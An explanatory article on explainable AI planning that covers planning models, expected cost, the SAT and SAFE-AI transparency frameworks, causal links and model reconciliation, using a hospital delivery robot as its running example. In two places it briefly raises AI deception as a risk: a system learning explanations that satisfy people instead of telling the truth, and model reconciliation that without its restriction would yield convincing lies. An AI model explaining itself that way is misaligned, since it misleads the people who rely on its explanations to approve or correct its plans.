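# How AI planning systems explain their plans: reasons, trade-offs, predicted outcomes and chances of failure

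## What a plan is and what there is to explain about it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out in advance which actions will lead from the present situation to a desired one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) lists energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control and search and rescue among its uses. Coding agents, which are language models that edit software through tools, now draft plans too, and a programmer can read the plan before the agent changes any files. Someone who has to approve a plan, or work next to the machine that carries it out, usually wants more than the list of steps. Research on explainable planning tries to provide the reason for a step, the plan's trade-offs, its predicted outcome and its chance of failure.

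### Plans and planning models

A planner is a program that searches for a plan using a planning model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines this model as five parts: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has conditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner works out the next state by removing the facts the action makes false and adding those it makes true.

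A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if carrying it out from the starting state ends in a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

A hospital robot might have to carry medicine to a ward. It can go by the main corridor, which takes 6 minutes, but on 20% of trips it gets blocked there and the delivery fails. Or it can go by a service passage, which takes 10 minutes and fails on 5% of trips. The 10 minutes include the time to fetch a badge, which the robot needs to unlock a door in the passage. In the planning model, holding the badge is an effect of "fetch the badge" and a condition of "unlock the door". A valid plan for this route is to fetch the badge, unlock the door, drive through the passage and hand over the medicine. Without the first step, the robot cannot unlock the door, so the plan is invalid.

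Real hospitals have machines much like this one. Medical Xpress (2022) described Moxi, a delivery robot that opens security doors by holding its wrist up to a detector on the wall. At one hospital, Moxi could not yet use the elevators, so it waited beside them and asked aloud for help. Blocked corridors are also a realistic worry, because delivery robots share corridors and elevators with people (*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, 2026).

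### When outcomes are uncertain

The planning model above gives every action exactly one result, so it can't represent a corridor that might be blocked. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a planning model that can, because each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities and costs or rewards. A fixed list of actions may then be insufficient, because the robot can end up in a state that the list doesn't cover. The usual solution to an MDP is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The robot's policy would include what to do when a trolley blocks the way.

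To compare the routes, the planner needs a price for failure. Suppose the hospital counts a failed delivery as 60 minutes, on top of the travel time. Somebody has to choose that figure; the planner cannot derive it. The expected cost of a route, meaning its average cost over many trips, is then

expected cost = *t* + *p* × *L*

where *t* is the travel time, *p* the failure probability and *L* the cost of a failure.

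| Route | Travel time | Failure probability | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 6 minutes | 20% | 6 + 0.2 × 60 = 18 |
| Service passage | 10 minutes | 5% | 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13 |

The robot goes through the passage. That trip takes 10 minutes if it goes well and 70 if it does not, so no single trip takes 13 minutes.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns its policy by trial and error, the same comparison is made between Q-values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines a Q-value as the return, or total reward, that a system expects if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. If costs count as negative rewards, "fetch the badge" has a Q-value of −13 at the start and "enter the corridor" has −18, so a policy that always picks the highest Q-value sends the robot for the badge. Most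 systems also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below one. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this keeps the total finite when a constant reward continues forever. The robot's errand is short, so it doesn't need discounting.

A planner can account for failure without assigning it a cost. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a building site where either a robot or a human worker can install the plumbing. The robot costs 5 units and succeeds with probability 0.95, while the worker costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.98. The planner keeps costs low while requiring the whole mission to succeed with probability of at least 0.95. Under a similar requirement, the hospital robot would still take the passage, because the corridor succeeds only 80% of the time. The plan would be the same, but the correct explanation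 would cite the required success probability instead of the cost of failure.

### Four things to tell a nurse

A nurse waiting for medicine sees the robot set off to collect a badge. The badge opens the locked passage door, but that doesn't explain why the robot is using the passage when the corridor is four minutes quicker. Taking the passage reduces the probability of failure from 20% to 5%. At 60 minutes per failure, this saves nine minutes on average, which is more than the extra four minutes the route takes.

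The nurse may care about neither point and only want to know what will probably happen, which is that the medicine will arrive through the passage in ten minutes. The chance of failure is a separate thing to explain, and here it is one trip in twenty. Human-factors researchers arrange similar content in levels, in a scheme called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT).

One of these pieces of information can be right while another is wrong. Suppose the planning model is out of date and the passage actually fails on 30% of trips. The true expected time for the passage is then 28 minutes, and the robot should have used the corridor. The explanation of the badge is still correct, but a nurse who heard only that would not learn that the plan is bad.

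### Where explainable planning came from

According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), work on programs that give reasons goes back more than four decades, to expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules written by specialists. In planning, a handful of groups worked around 2010 on turning a planner's output into readable text or speech and on describing how the steps of a plan depend on one another.

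The field got its present name and agenda from Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had recently launched a programme on explainable AI that dealt mainly with machine learning. Fox and colleagues argued that planning was a more promising place to start, because a planner works from an explicit model that a person can read too. They listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

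- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else?
- Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do I need to replan now?
- Why do I not need to replan now?

They also distinguished making sense of a plan, which the earlier work had attempted, from explaining why the planner made its decisions.

Fox and colleagues' optimism about planning needs some qualification. Čyras and colleagues hold that manipulating symbols is not enough to make a modern reasoning system explainable. Fox and colleagues also concede that mathematicians understand linear programming thoroughly but still find it hard to explain a particular result without appealing to authority. An explicit model gives an explanation something to refer to, but doesn't show which part matters to the person asking.

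By 2020 the field had its own workshop at the main planning conference, and Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) surveyed several distinct lines of work in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*. They judge an explanation successful if it lets the person verify that the plan has the property in question, such as being optimal. Such explanations are often contrastive, meaning they show that an alternative the person had in mind is impossible or no better. On this view, people need explanations because they cannot search as many possibilities as the planner can, or because they understand the task differently. In more recent work, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to handle a user's questions, in conversation, about what a planner can and cannot achieve.

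### What falls short of an explanation

The easiest thing for a system to provide is a log of its computations. Early expert systems did this by printing the rules that had led to a conclusion. According to Čyras and colleagues, critics objected that these traces left out the system's general goals and its strategy for reaching them. A log can also be too long to use. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that a formal proof of optimality can run to gigabits, which makes it useless to a person, though it may suit another program. The nurse would have to know to look for the numbers 18 and 13 in the robot's log.

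A bare statement of the plan has the opposite fault. It is short and readable but leaves out what the plan is based on. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners who use coding agents. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result later or could undo it. One described a plan that included an impossible dependency because the agent had overlooked a network constraint documented deep inside another team's wiki. A list of steps does not show which ones depend on a guess. A sample of ten people from the researchers' own contacts cannot show how common this problem is, but the hospital robot's plan has it too. The step "drive through the passage" looks the same whether the 5% comes from last month's trips or from a brochure.

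Describing the algorithm does not help most people. Many planners choose actions by estimating the remaining distance to the goal on a simplified version of the problem. Fox and colleagues think these are the wrong terms for explaining a plan to a person, but they also warn against stating the obvious, such as "Because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of nearly any step in a sensible plan. They argue that people who ask for an explanation believe the system has some knowledge they lack, and are trying to get it.

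So the same sentence can explain something to one listener and nothing to another. Fox and colleagues use a plan for two planetary rovers and ask why one of them takes a rock sample. The reply that it will transmit the rock data later is true, but anyone can see that from the plan, which has only twelve steps. A better reply explains why this rover took the sample instead of the other. In the hospital example, the remark about the locked door helps a nurse on a first shift, but the porter who locks the door already knows.

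### One plan or all of them

An explanation can be local, covering a single decision, or global, covering the system's behaviour in general. "The robot took the passage this morning because the corridor fails on 20% of trips" is local. A global explanation would be that, as long as conditions in the passage stay the same, the robot takes it whenever the corridor's failure probability is above about 12%. At that probability, both routes have an expected cost of 13 minutes. If the corridor empties at night and its failure probability falls to 5%, its expected cost drops to 9 minutes and the robot takes the corridor. A nurse who had heard only the local explanation might well expect it to take the passage at night too.

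Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers on explaining learned policies, sorts them more finely, by whether they explain a whole policy, one stretch of behaviour or one action. The robot's global rule fits in a sentence because its model has two routes. A policy stored in a neural network can't be read as a rule in this way, so a common remedy is to train a simpler model, often a decision tree, to imitate it. The tree is readable, but it only approximates the network's policy and can disagree with it on the case someone is asking about.

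### Who asks, and what for

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the people who write planning algorithms, the people who write planning models and the people who use the resulting plans. An explanation of the search itself helps only those who write the algorithms. Explanations that refer to the planning model's facts, conditions and costs are more useful to the other two groups. Vázquez and colleagues use language models to write separate explanations of the same plan for planning and robotics experts, for finance and administrative staff, and for people with no relevant background.

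How a person will use an explanation matters more than their job title. Developers often use one for debugging. If the corridor fails on 2% of trips but somebody typed 20, the expected time for the corridor should have been 7.2 minutes, and the robot should not have gone for the badge. An explanation that shows the 20% lets the developer catch the mistake, which the four-step plan alone does not reveal.

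An operator may have to approve a plan before the system carries it out. This was once a concern for mission controllers and is now routine in office work. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system for agents that work under human supervision, the user must press "Accept" or type the word before the agent starts on its plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) reports a study of a similar plan mode for spreadsheets, which informed the one in Microsoft's Excel Copilot. Programmers already question their agents at this stage. One programmer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes asking an agent why the design needed two classes and why it had organized the folders the way it did.

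A plan can also affect people who had no say in it, such as the patient waiting for the medicine, and they may need grounds to object. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) includes fairness and legal requirements among the reasons for making a system explainable, along with safety, debugging and the user's acceptance of a decision. Sreedharan and colleagues add that a decision should change if the stated reason for it stops being true, which gives an objection some force. In their example, a bank that refuses a loan for lack of collateral should reverse its refusal once the applicant produces collateral.

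The nurse faces a more everyday decision about whether to give the robot the next delivery at all. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle*, a review of 40 studies of robots in hospitals, found that some staff were uncomfortable assigning tasks to robots that had behaved inconsistently before. In one of the studies, employees went back to doing the work themselves and refused to use the robots again. They may have been right, since some robots are not worth using. But a robot with a 5% chance of failure per trip will fail twice in forty trips on average, and a nurse who was never told that figure can judge the robot only by those two failures.

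## Frameworks that sort explanations into layers

A designer deciding what the hospital robot's screen should show can start from a published scheme. Several research groups have sorted the possible content of an explanation into levels or types of question, which makes it harder to forget a whole category, such as the chance of failure. The schemes are similar, and two of them use the same three steps, but they sort content by different criteria. For example, one scheme puts the robot's goal on Level 1, while another puts it on Level 2.

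### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes the SAT model, which lists what software should show about itself so that an operator can judge the plans it proposes. Chen and colleagues wrote the paper for the US Army Research Laboratory at a time when the military wanted one operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles instead of steering each by hand. The model's three levels come from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, meaning a person's knowledge of what is going on in a changing environment.

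Endsley's levels are perception, comprehension and projection, and each builds on the one before. A pilot close to landing perceives the altitude and the rate of descent, comprehends that the aircraft is too low for its distance from the runway, and projects that it will touch down short.

Endsley's levels describe what the pilot knows about the whole situation. Chen and colleagues used the same three steps for the SAT levels, which describe only what an agent shows about itself. An agent here is a robot or program that pursues a goal on its own.

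| SAT level | What the agent shows | The hospital robot's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed actions | "Delivering medicine to the ward. Next: fetch badge, unlock passage door, drive through passage." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The passage door needs a badge. The corridor is four minutes quicker, but deliveries fail there more often." |
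| 3 | Its predicted outcome, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in these predictions | "Arrival in 10 minutes. Chance of failure 5%, estimated from 40 trips." |

Level 2 also covers what the surroundings make possible. On the planned display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies foot soldiers, a green eye marks ground with a clear line of sight, and other icons warn of terrain that could overheat the robot. Level 2 reasons can be shown without words. In one design Chen and colleagues describe, vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. This lets the operator see why the software didn't select the nearest vehicle.

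Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels are not cumulative. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (Levels 1 and 3). A nurse with a patient in pain could act on "passage, ten minutes, 5% chance of failure" without being told about the badge.

Chen and colleagues want trust to match reliability, so they do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case. If the passage failed on 30% of trips and the robot's screen showed this, the nurse should trust the robot less, and the display would have worked as intended.

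### Sorting by question, by need and by what the agent models

Lim and Dey started instead with the questions people ask. They studied context-aware applications, which react to sensor data, as when a phone mutes itself in a meeting. Users asked a wider range of questions than existing systems could answer, so Lim and Dey built a toolkit that generates eight types of explanation: what, why, why not, how to, what if, inputs, outputs and certainty. These types are not ranked. For example, the nurse might ask "why not the corridor?" without caring what the robot is doing now.

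Fox, Long and Magazzeni's six questions for planners form a similar framework, but all six begin with "why". The list alone would not prompt anyone to state the arrival time or the chance of failure.

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) also uses Endsley's three levels, but sorts explanations by what a person needs to know to do a job. Level 1 explanations cover what the system did or decided. Level 2 explanations cover why, and what this means for the system's goals. Level 3 explanations help the person predict what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it to do something else. Sanneman and Shah describe SAT as agent-centred and SAFE-AI as human-centred, and regard the two as complementary.

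This shifts some content between levels. SAT puts the agent's goal on Level 1, while Sanneman and Shah put it on Level 2, because a goal explains an action. They also add counterfactuals (what would happen if something were different) to Level 3. A plan is Level 1 when the planner produces it, but becomes Level 3 once the robot is carrying it out, because people can then see from it what the robot will do next.

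| What the nurse hears | SAT | Lim and Dey | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is to get the medicine to the ward | Level 1 | Why | Level 2 |
| The robot's route is the passage | Level 1 | What | Level 1 as a proposal, Level 3 on the way |
| The passage door needs a badge | Level 2 | Why | Level 2 |
| The corridor costs more on average | Level 2 | Why not | Level 2 |
| The trip has a 5% chance of failure | Level 3 | Certainty | Level 3 |
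| The robot would take the corridor if it failed there on fewer than about 12% of trips | No set level | How to | Level 3 |

The numbering varies even more in other fields. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) also builds on Endsley's levels, but its Level 2 covers how the car interprets the objects around it and their movements. Readers therefore need to check which scheme a paper is using when it mentions a "Level 2 explanation".

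Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, sort by something else again, namely what the agent models when it makes a decision. They adapted their levels from research on animal behaviour, where a monkey's alarm call might be an automatic reaction to a snake or might involve a belief about a predator nearby. Their main example is a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and they list explanations such a car might have to give:

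- Reactive: the car's software did not recognize a person pushing a bicycle.
- Disposition: the car was keeping to the right lane because its exit was coming up.
- Social: the software predicted that the pedestrian would give way.
- Cultural: the car had the right of way, and the software assumed that the pedestrian would expect it to keep going.

Alongside these four levels, Dazeley and colleagues include meta-explanations, which describe how the system produced or selected its explanation. They want these because a system that learns to give explanations people accept may learn to satisfy people instead of telling the truth.

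For the hospital robot, the disposition level covers nearly everything in the SAT table, since the robot's goal, reasons and forecasts all come from its own planning model. The scheme is therefore too coarse to help a designer choose between showing a trade-off and showing a failure probability. It is more useful when the robot's decision depends on what people do. If the robot waits at the passage door because it predicts that a porter is about to come through, the explanation has to mention the porter's expected behaviour, and SAT has no separate level for that.

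### Where a trade-off belongs

The trade-off in the robot's Level 2 message is that the corridor is quicker but deliveries fail there more often. Chen and colleagues list trade-offs between alternatives under Level 2, together with risk. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, also include displays of the Pareto frontier in their Level 2 material. The Pareto frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal options, meaning those for which any alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another. This placement makes sense for someone reading the display, because a trade-off is a reason for the choice.

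However, the robot needs the predictions in Level 3 to compute that reason. The planner chooses the passage only because it predicts fewer failures there, and the travel times it weighs against those failures are also predictions.

The reason for the badge, by contrast, follows from the conditions of the action "unlock the door" and does not involve probability. So Level 2 includes both reasons that depend on forecasts of how a trip will go and reasons that do not.

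Sanneman and Shah's own example has a similar overlap. In it, an engineer monitoring a planetary rover has one question for each level. At Level 1, the engineer asks for the current battery level. At Level 2, the engineer asks how much power the rover needs to reach the next location, which is already a forecast. At Level 3, the engineer asks whether the battery will last for the journey and the scientific task there, and can answer much of this by combining the first two answers. Chen and colleagues also list past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. That is reasonable, since the robot's 40 recorded trips are both a reason for choosing the passage and the basis for the 5%.

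The levels order the information on a display, not the steps the planner takes to produce it. Endsley's pilot comprehends a situation before projecting what will happen next. A planner that compares expected costs has to predict the outcomes of possible routes before it can choose one, so it works out the route shown at Level 1 last.

A wrong forecast can affect all three levels. If deliveries through the passage really fail on 30% of trips, the Level 2 claim that they fail more often in the corridor is also false, and the Level 1 plan is a poor one. A nurse who sees only Levels 1 and 2 still sees the claim that the passage is safer, but not the figures needed to question it. Experiments that add the levels one at a time have the same problem, because a display without Level 3 may already show people some predictions as reasons.

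### Letting the person inform the agent

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) revise SAT in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* and call its three original levels independent. The levels are independent in a display, which can show any one without the others, but the paper's account of how an agent decides connects all three in loops. The agent's choice of plan limits the outcomes it has to predict, a change in its reasoning changes its predictions, and a failed prediction makes it replan.

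They illustrate this with a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. It meets an obstruction on the way to the tree and uses that experience to plan a different route to the sign, but it gets stuck in mud on the new route. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it switches to the goal of getting out of the mud, and its reasons and predictions change too. An explanation that was right when the vehicle set off is now out of date. This is why the revised model treats transparency as something the agent has to maintain during the task.

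The 2018 revision also lets the operator correct the agent's plan, reasoning or projections, whereas in the 2014 model information went only from the agent to the operator. Suppose an agent reports that its plan takes three constraints into account. The operator may know from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant and tell the agent to ignore it. Without the agent's explanation, the operator might not have realized that this constraint was making the plan worse.

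The hospital robot could accept corrections at every level. At Level 1, a nurse could change the destination. At Level 2, she could say that this medicine isn't urgent and that a failed delivery should count as only 20 extra minutes instead of 60. The expected total is then 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 10 minutes for the corridor and 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 11 for the passage, so the robot should switch to the corridor. At Level 3, a porter could report that builders have left equipment in the passage. If this raises the passage's failure probability to 30%, the robot should also switch to the corridor. The Level 2 and Level 3 corrections lead to the same new route, but the robot would have to give different reasons for it.

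Two-way SAT also covers teamwork. The agent should show what it has inferred about the people it works with and which tasks it assumes are theirs. The Autonomous Squad Member displays its interpretation of what the squad is doing, so a soldier can notice a mistake. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, similarly recommends that a system explain its task, its equipment and its role in the team, though it doesn't use the SAT levels. In one sample message, the system warns that it is over-sensitive to noise in a certain type of data. In another, it leaves an ethical judgement to the person and offers only a statistical summary. SAT's Level 3 can include a known weakness, but none of the three original levels covers who should decide what.

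The case for two-way communication is based more on argument than on tests. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that it could make people less likely to accept bad advice. They cite a study of flight planning in which 36% of the participants who saw a poor recommendation before exploring on their own chose it. The study shows the danger of one-way advice, but it does not show that two-way communication removes that danger. The experiments in their own programmes tested what the agent told the person, and the researchers left the effect of a two-way display to future work.

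They also saw a practical obstacle to a chat box, which would need either extensive user training or an agent with a robust ability to read natural language. Language-model agents have that ability. The programmer who asked a coding agent why its design needed two classes was asking for Level 2 content, and could have objected to the answer in the next message. But such an agent may have no stored quantity for the objection to change. When the nurse lowers the penalty for a failed delivery to 20 minutes, the robot's planner recalculates both routes. A language-model agent told "this isn't urgent" writes a new plan, but that remark may not be the reason the new plan differs from the old one.

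### How much detail is enough

SAT can be criticised for specifying what kind of content a designer should show but not how much. "The constraints the agent considered" might mean one locked door, or every door, lift and charging point in the planning model. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that showing more information gives the operator more to read and can add to their workload.

More detail can also make decisions worse. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review a study in which RoboLeader, an agent that manages a group of robots, recommended route changes for a convoy. When participants knew little about the alternative route, they were less complacent if the message gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. If the message also gave the age of the report, as in "1 hour", they did about as badly as people who got no reason. Both messages are Level 2, so SAT gives no grounds for preferring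 the shorter one. The cause may be ambiguity rather than the quantity of information, since fog reported an hour ago may have lifted.

Sanneman and Shah would decide how much to explain by analysing the task. The designer lists a person's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, and then the information each decision needs at all three levels. The nurse has to decide whether to wait for the robot or send a colleague, and for that needs the robot's arrival time and its chance of failure. Information about the badge is useful to whoever looks after the badges. To check the result, Sanneman and Shah propose freezing a simulation at random moments and asking people questions like the three about the rover's battery. A wrong answer means that the person missed something they needed, according to the analysis.

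They would then trim the content to fit the person's workload. As a guide, they cite the old rule that short-term memory holds seven items, give or take two, and they distinguish the load of a single message from that of all the messages in a given period. Research on explanation length is mixed. Some of the work they review suggests that shorter explanations are easier to interpret, while another study found that completeness improved people's accuracy and trust more than conciseness did.

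Another response is to let people ask questions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends treating explanation as a series of questions and answers, in which the system gives only information relevant to the question. A person can ask without words, by clicking on part of a display. Dazeley and colleagues also propose that the system use people's reactions to judge how general or detailed its next answer should be. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) presents a system that can discuss a fixed explanation in free-form conversation with people who are not AI experts. For SAT, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues similarly suggest that the operator tell the agent what information they need.

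Follow-up questions help only with things a person thinks to ask about. A nurse who wonders about the badge will ask, and she loses little if she doesn't. But if the 5% chance of failure came from a brochure instead of recorded trips, nothing on the screen would prompt her to question it. So a designer can leave the badge for a follow-up question, but the robot should show the chance of failure and its source without being asked.

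## Why a step is in the plan

If the nurse asks why the robot is fetching a badge, the robot can point to a later step that needs it. This is the oldest kind of reason in explainable planning, and researchers call the connection between the two steps a causal link. This reason tells her what the badge is for, but it may not convince her if her beliefs about the building differ from the robot's. Model reconciliation methods therefore try to identify which fact the person lacks.

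### Following the links to the goal

In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz define a causal link as a connection between two actions through a fact. The earlier action makes the fact true, the later action requires it, and no action in between makes it false. A link can also begin at the starting state or end at the goal.

The hospital robot's links follow from its list of actions:

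| Action | Conditions | Effects | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the badge | Robot is at the pharmacy | Robot has the badge | 3 |
| Unlock the door | Robot has the badge | Passage door is unlocked | 1 |
| Drive through the passage | Robot is at the pharmacy; passage door is unlocked | Robot is at the ward, not at the pharmacy | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Drive along the corridor | Robot is at the pharmacy | Robot is at the ward, not at the pharmacy | 5 + 12 = 17 |
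| Hand over the medicine | Robot is at the ward; robot has the medicine | Ward has the medicine | 1 |

The robot starts at the pharmacy with the medicine, and the passage door is locked. The goal is for the ward to have the medicine. This kind of planning model has no probabilities, so the second number for each drive stands for the expected time lost to a failure. The totals are still 13 minutes for the passage and 18 for the corridor.

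A program can recover the links from a finished plan by taking each condition and looking backwards for the nearest action that makes it true. Working back from the goal, it finds the reason for the badge in four steps:

1. The ward must have the medicine, and "hand over the medicine" achieves this.
2. Handing over requires the robot to be at the ward, and "drive through the passage" gets it there.
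3. Driving through requires an unlocked door, and "unlock the door" provides one.
4. Unlocking requires the badge, and "fetch the badge" provides it.

The answer to the nurse gives this in reverse order: the robot is fetching the badge to unlock the passage door, so it can drive to the ward and hand over the medicine.

*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) turns such a chain into a formal proof. Its rules count a step as necessary if it makes part of the goal true or meets a condition of another necessary step. Further rules cover planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, where a step can also be in the plan because it belongs to a task the user set. In the paper's example, a phone assistant tells someone to open the photo album. The user needs the album to select a picture, must select a picture before pressing "send by e-mail",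 and must press that button as part of the task of sending the picture.

These proofs are correct as long as the planner is correct, and the prototype found them within a few seconds. They can get long, because explaining one step in a plan of hundreds may take dozens of links. Seegebarth and colleagues shorten them by letting a large task inherit the links of its parts. The hospital robot could treat fetching the badge and unlocking the door as one task, "get access to the passage", and explain that task instead of each step.

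"Necessary" here means only necessary to this plan. The proof shows that the plan depends on the badge, but the robot could also reach the ward by the corridor, without a badge.

Causal links were originally a tool for building plans. Partial-order planners, like the one McAllester and Rosenblatt describe in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, leave the order of steps open for as long as possible. A causal link records which step supplies a condition that another step needs, so that the planner can prevent other steps from undoing the condition in between. In *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013), actions can have several possible outcomes, and a link starts from one of them. The link then records what the step is meant to achieve, although the step may fail to achieve it.

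### When a link gives the wrong reason

Suppose the hospital also requires the passage door to be locked at the end. The plan gets a fifth step, "lock the door", which has an unlocked door as its condition. The step "unlock the door" supplies that condition, so there is a causal link between the two steps. A program that treats causal links as purposes will report that the robot unlocks the door in order to lock it.

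Lindner and Olz found this fault in several published methods. In their version, a robot serves the last coke from a fridge that it has to keep stocked, and the explanation is that it serves the coke so that it can refill the fridge. If the program shortens this by skipping the middle of the chain, the explanation becomes that serving the coke puts coke in the fridge. A reason can also have no link. A robot may apologize because it passed too close to someone, but nothing has to be true before it can say sorry, so the apology has no condition to link to.

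Lindner and Olz propose a counterfactual test for finding the fact that makes a step necessary. A fact that holds just before the step passes the test if, were it false, some of the remaining steps could reach the goal without that step. For the badge, this fact is that the door is locked. If the door had been unlocked, the robot could have driven through and handed over the medicine without the first two steps.

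The causal link records what the badge makes possible, and the test identifies the fact about the building that makes the badge worth fetching. A nurse who disagrees with the robot may well disagree about that fact.

### Correcting the person's model

Suppose the nurse believes the passage door is unlocked, and the robot tells her it needs the badge to unlock it. She might guess that the door is locked, or she might decide the robot is following an old routine. The robot's answer is correct according to its planning model, but the trip for the badge still seems pointless given her belief about the door.

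Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call explanations that use only the system's own model a soliloquy. They suggest treating the person's picture of the task as a second planning model, with its own starting state, actions, costs and goal. An explanation is then a set of changes to the person's model. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the changed model:

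*C*(π, *M*) = *C*\*(*M*)

Here π is the robot's plan, *M* is the person's model after the changes, *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of the plan in that model, and *C*\*(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model.

In the nurse's original model, the fastest plan is to drive through the passage and hand over the medicine, which takes 8 + 1 = 9 minutes. The robot's plan takes 13, so it seems to her to waste four minutes. Once she learns that the door is locked, the nine-minute plan becomes impossible, which leaves 13 minutes by the passage or 18 by the corridor. "The passage door is locked" is therefore a complete explanation, because the robot's plan is now optimal in her model too.

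Every change to the nurse's model has to bring it closer to the robot's, so the robot cannot persuade the nurse with a claim that is false in its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction the same method would produce convincing lies.

A robot could also avoid the need to explain by doing what the person expects, which researchers call explicable planning. It would not help here, because the nurse expects the robot to drive through a locked door.

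### Four kinds of correction

People usually have more than one thing wrong. Suppose there is also an alarm in the passage, and the nurse's model differs from the robot's in four ways:

- She thinks the passage door is unlocked.
- She doesn't know that the alarm must be off before the robot drives through.
- She doesn't know that unlocking the door with the badge also turns off the alarm.
- She doesn't know that handing over the medicine also logs the delivery.

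The 2017 paper defines four kinds of explanation, which select different corrections from such a list.

| Kind | What the robot tells the nurse | Corrections | Is the plan now optimal in her model? | Could learning the rest change this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | The alarm must be off; unlocking turns it off; handing over logs the delivery | 3 | Yes, but only by luck | Not in this case |
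| Model patch | All four facts | 4 | Yes | No |
| Minimally complete | The door is locked | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally monotonic | The door is locked; unlocking turns off the alarm | 2 | Yes | No |

A plan patch gives every difference that concerns an action in the plan. It is easy to compute, but it can include useless details, such as the log, and omit errors about anything outside the plan. If the nurse also thought that deliveries almost never failed in the corridor, the plan patch wouldn't correct this error, because the corridor isn't in the plan. She would still think the robot had chosen the wrong route.

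A model patch gives every difference between the two models, so it always works as an explanation. In a real hospital, it might include hundreds of facts irrelevant to this delivery.

The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model. But the explanation can stop working when the person learns another true fact. Suppose the nurse has accepted that the door is locked, and a porter then mentions that the alarm must be off before anything drives through. Nothing in her model turns the alarm off, so she now thinks the robot's plan can't work.

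A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the smallest set of corrections after which the plan stays optimal, whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about. More than one set can qualify. For example, the robot could instead say that the alarm must be off and that unlocking the door turns it off. The nurse would then accept the badge as the way to deal with the alarm, though she would still wrongly believe that the door is unlocked.

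The 2017 paper illustrates the same problem with Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Telling the operator that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the step "tuck". But if the operator later learns that the torso must also be low, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because the operator doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

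Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving details out of explanations, noting that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. That seems right for a visitor who sees the robot once. But a nurse who works with it every day will keep learning facts about the building, so the longer explanation is probably worth her time.

### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program searches through versions of the nurse's model. It starts with the model as it is, then tries each correction alone, then each pair, and so on, until it finds a version in which the robot's plan is optimal. With four differences there are 2⁴ = 16 versions, and here one correction is enough.

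The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and adds the nurse's errors back in. It looks for the largest set of errors for which the plan stays optimal under any combination of them. The explanation consists of corrections to her other errors.

Both searches can be slow, because the program has to find an optimal plan in each version to tell whether the robot's plan is also optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on three standard planning problems: stacking blocks, delivering goods and directing rovers. They made the "human" models by deleting random conditions and effects from the correct ones. With ten differences between the models, the minimally complete explanations for the blocks problems had two or three corrections and the minimally monotonic ones had three to five. The delivery problems had only five differences, and both kinds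 of explanation had to correct four or all five of them.

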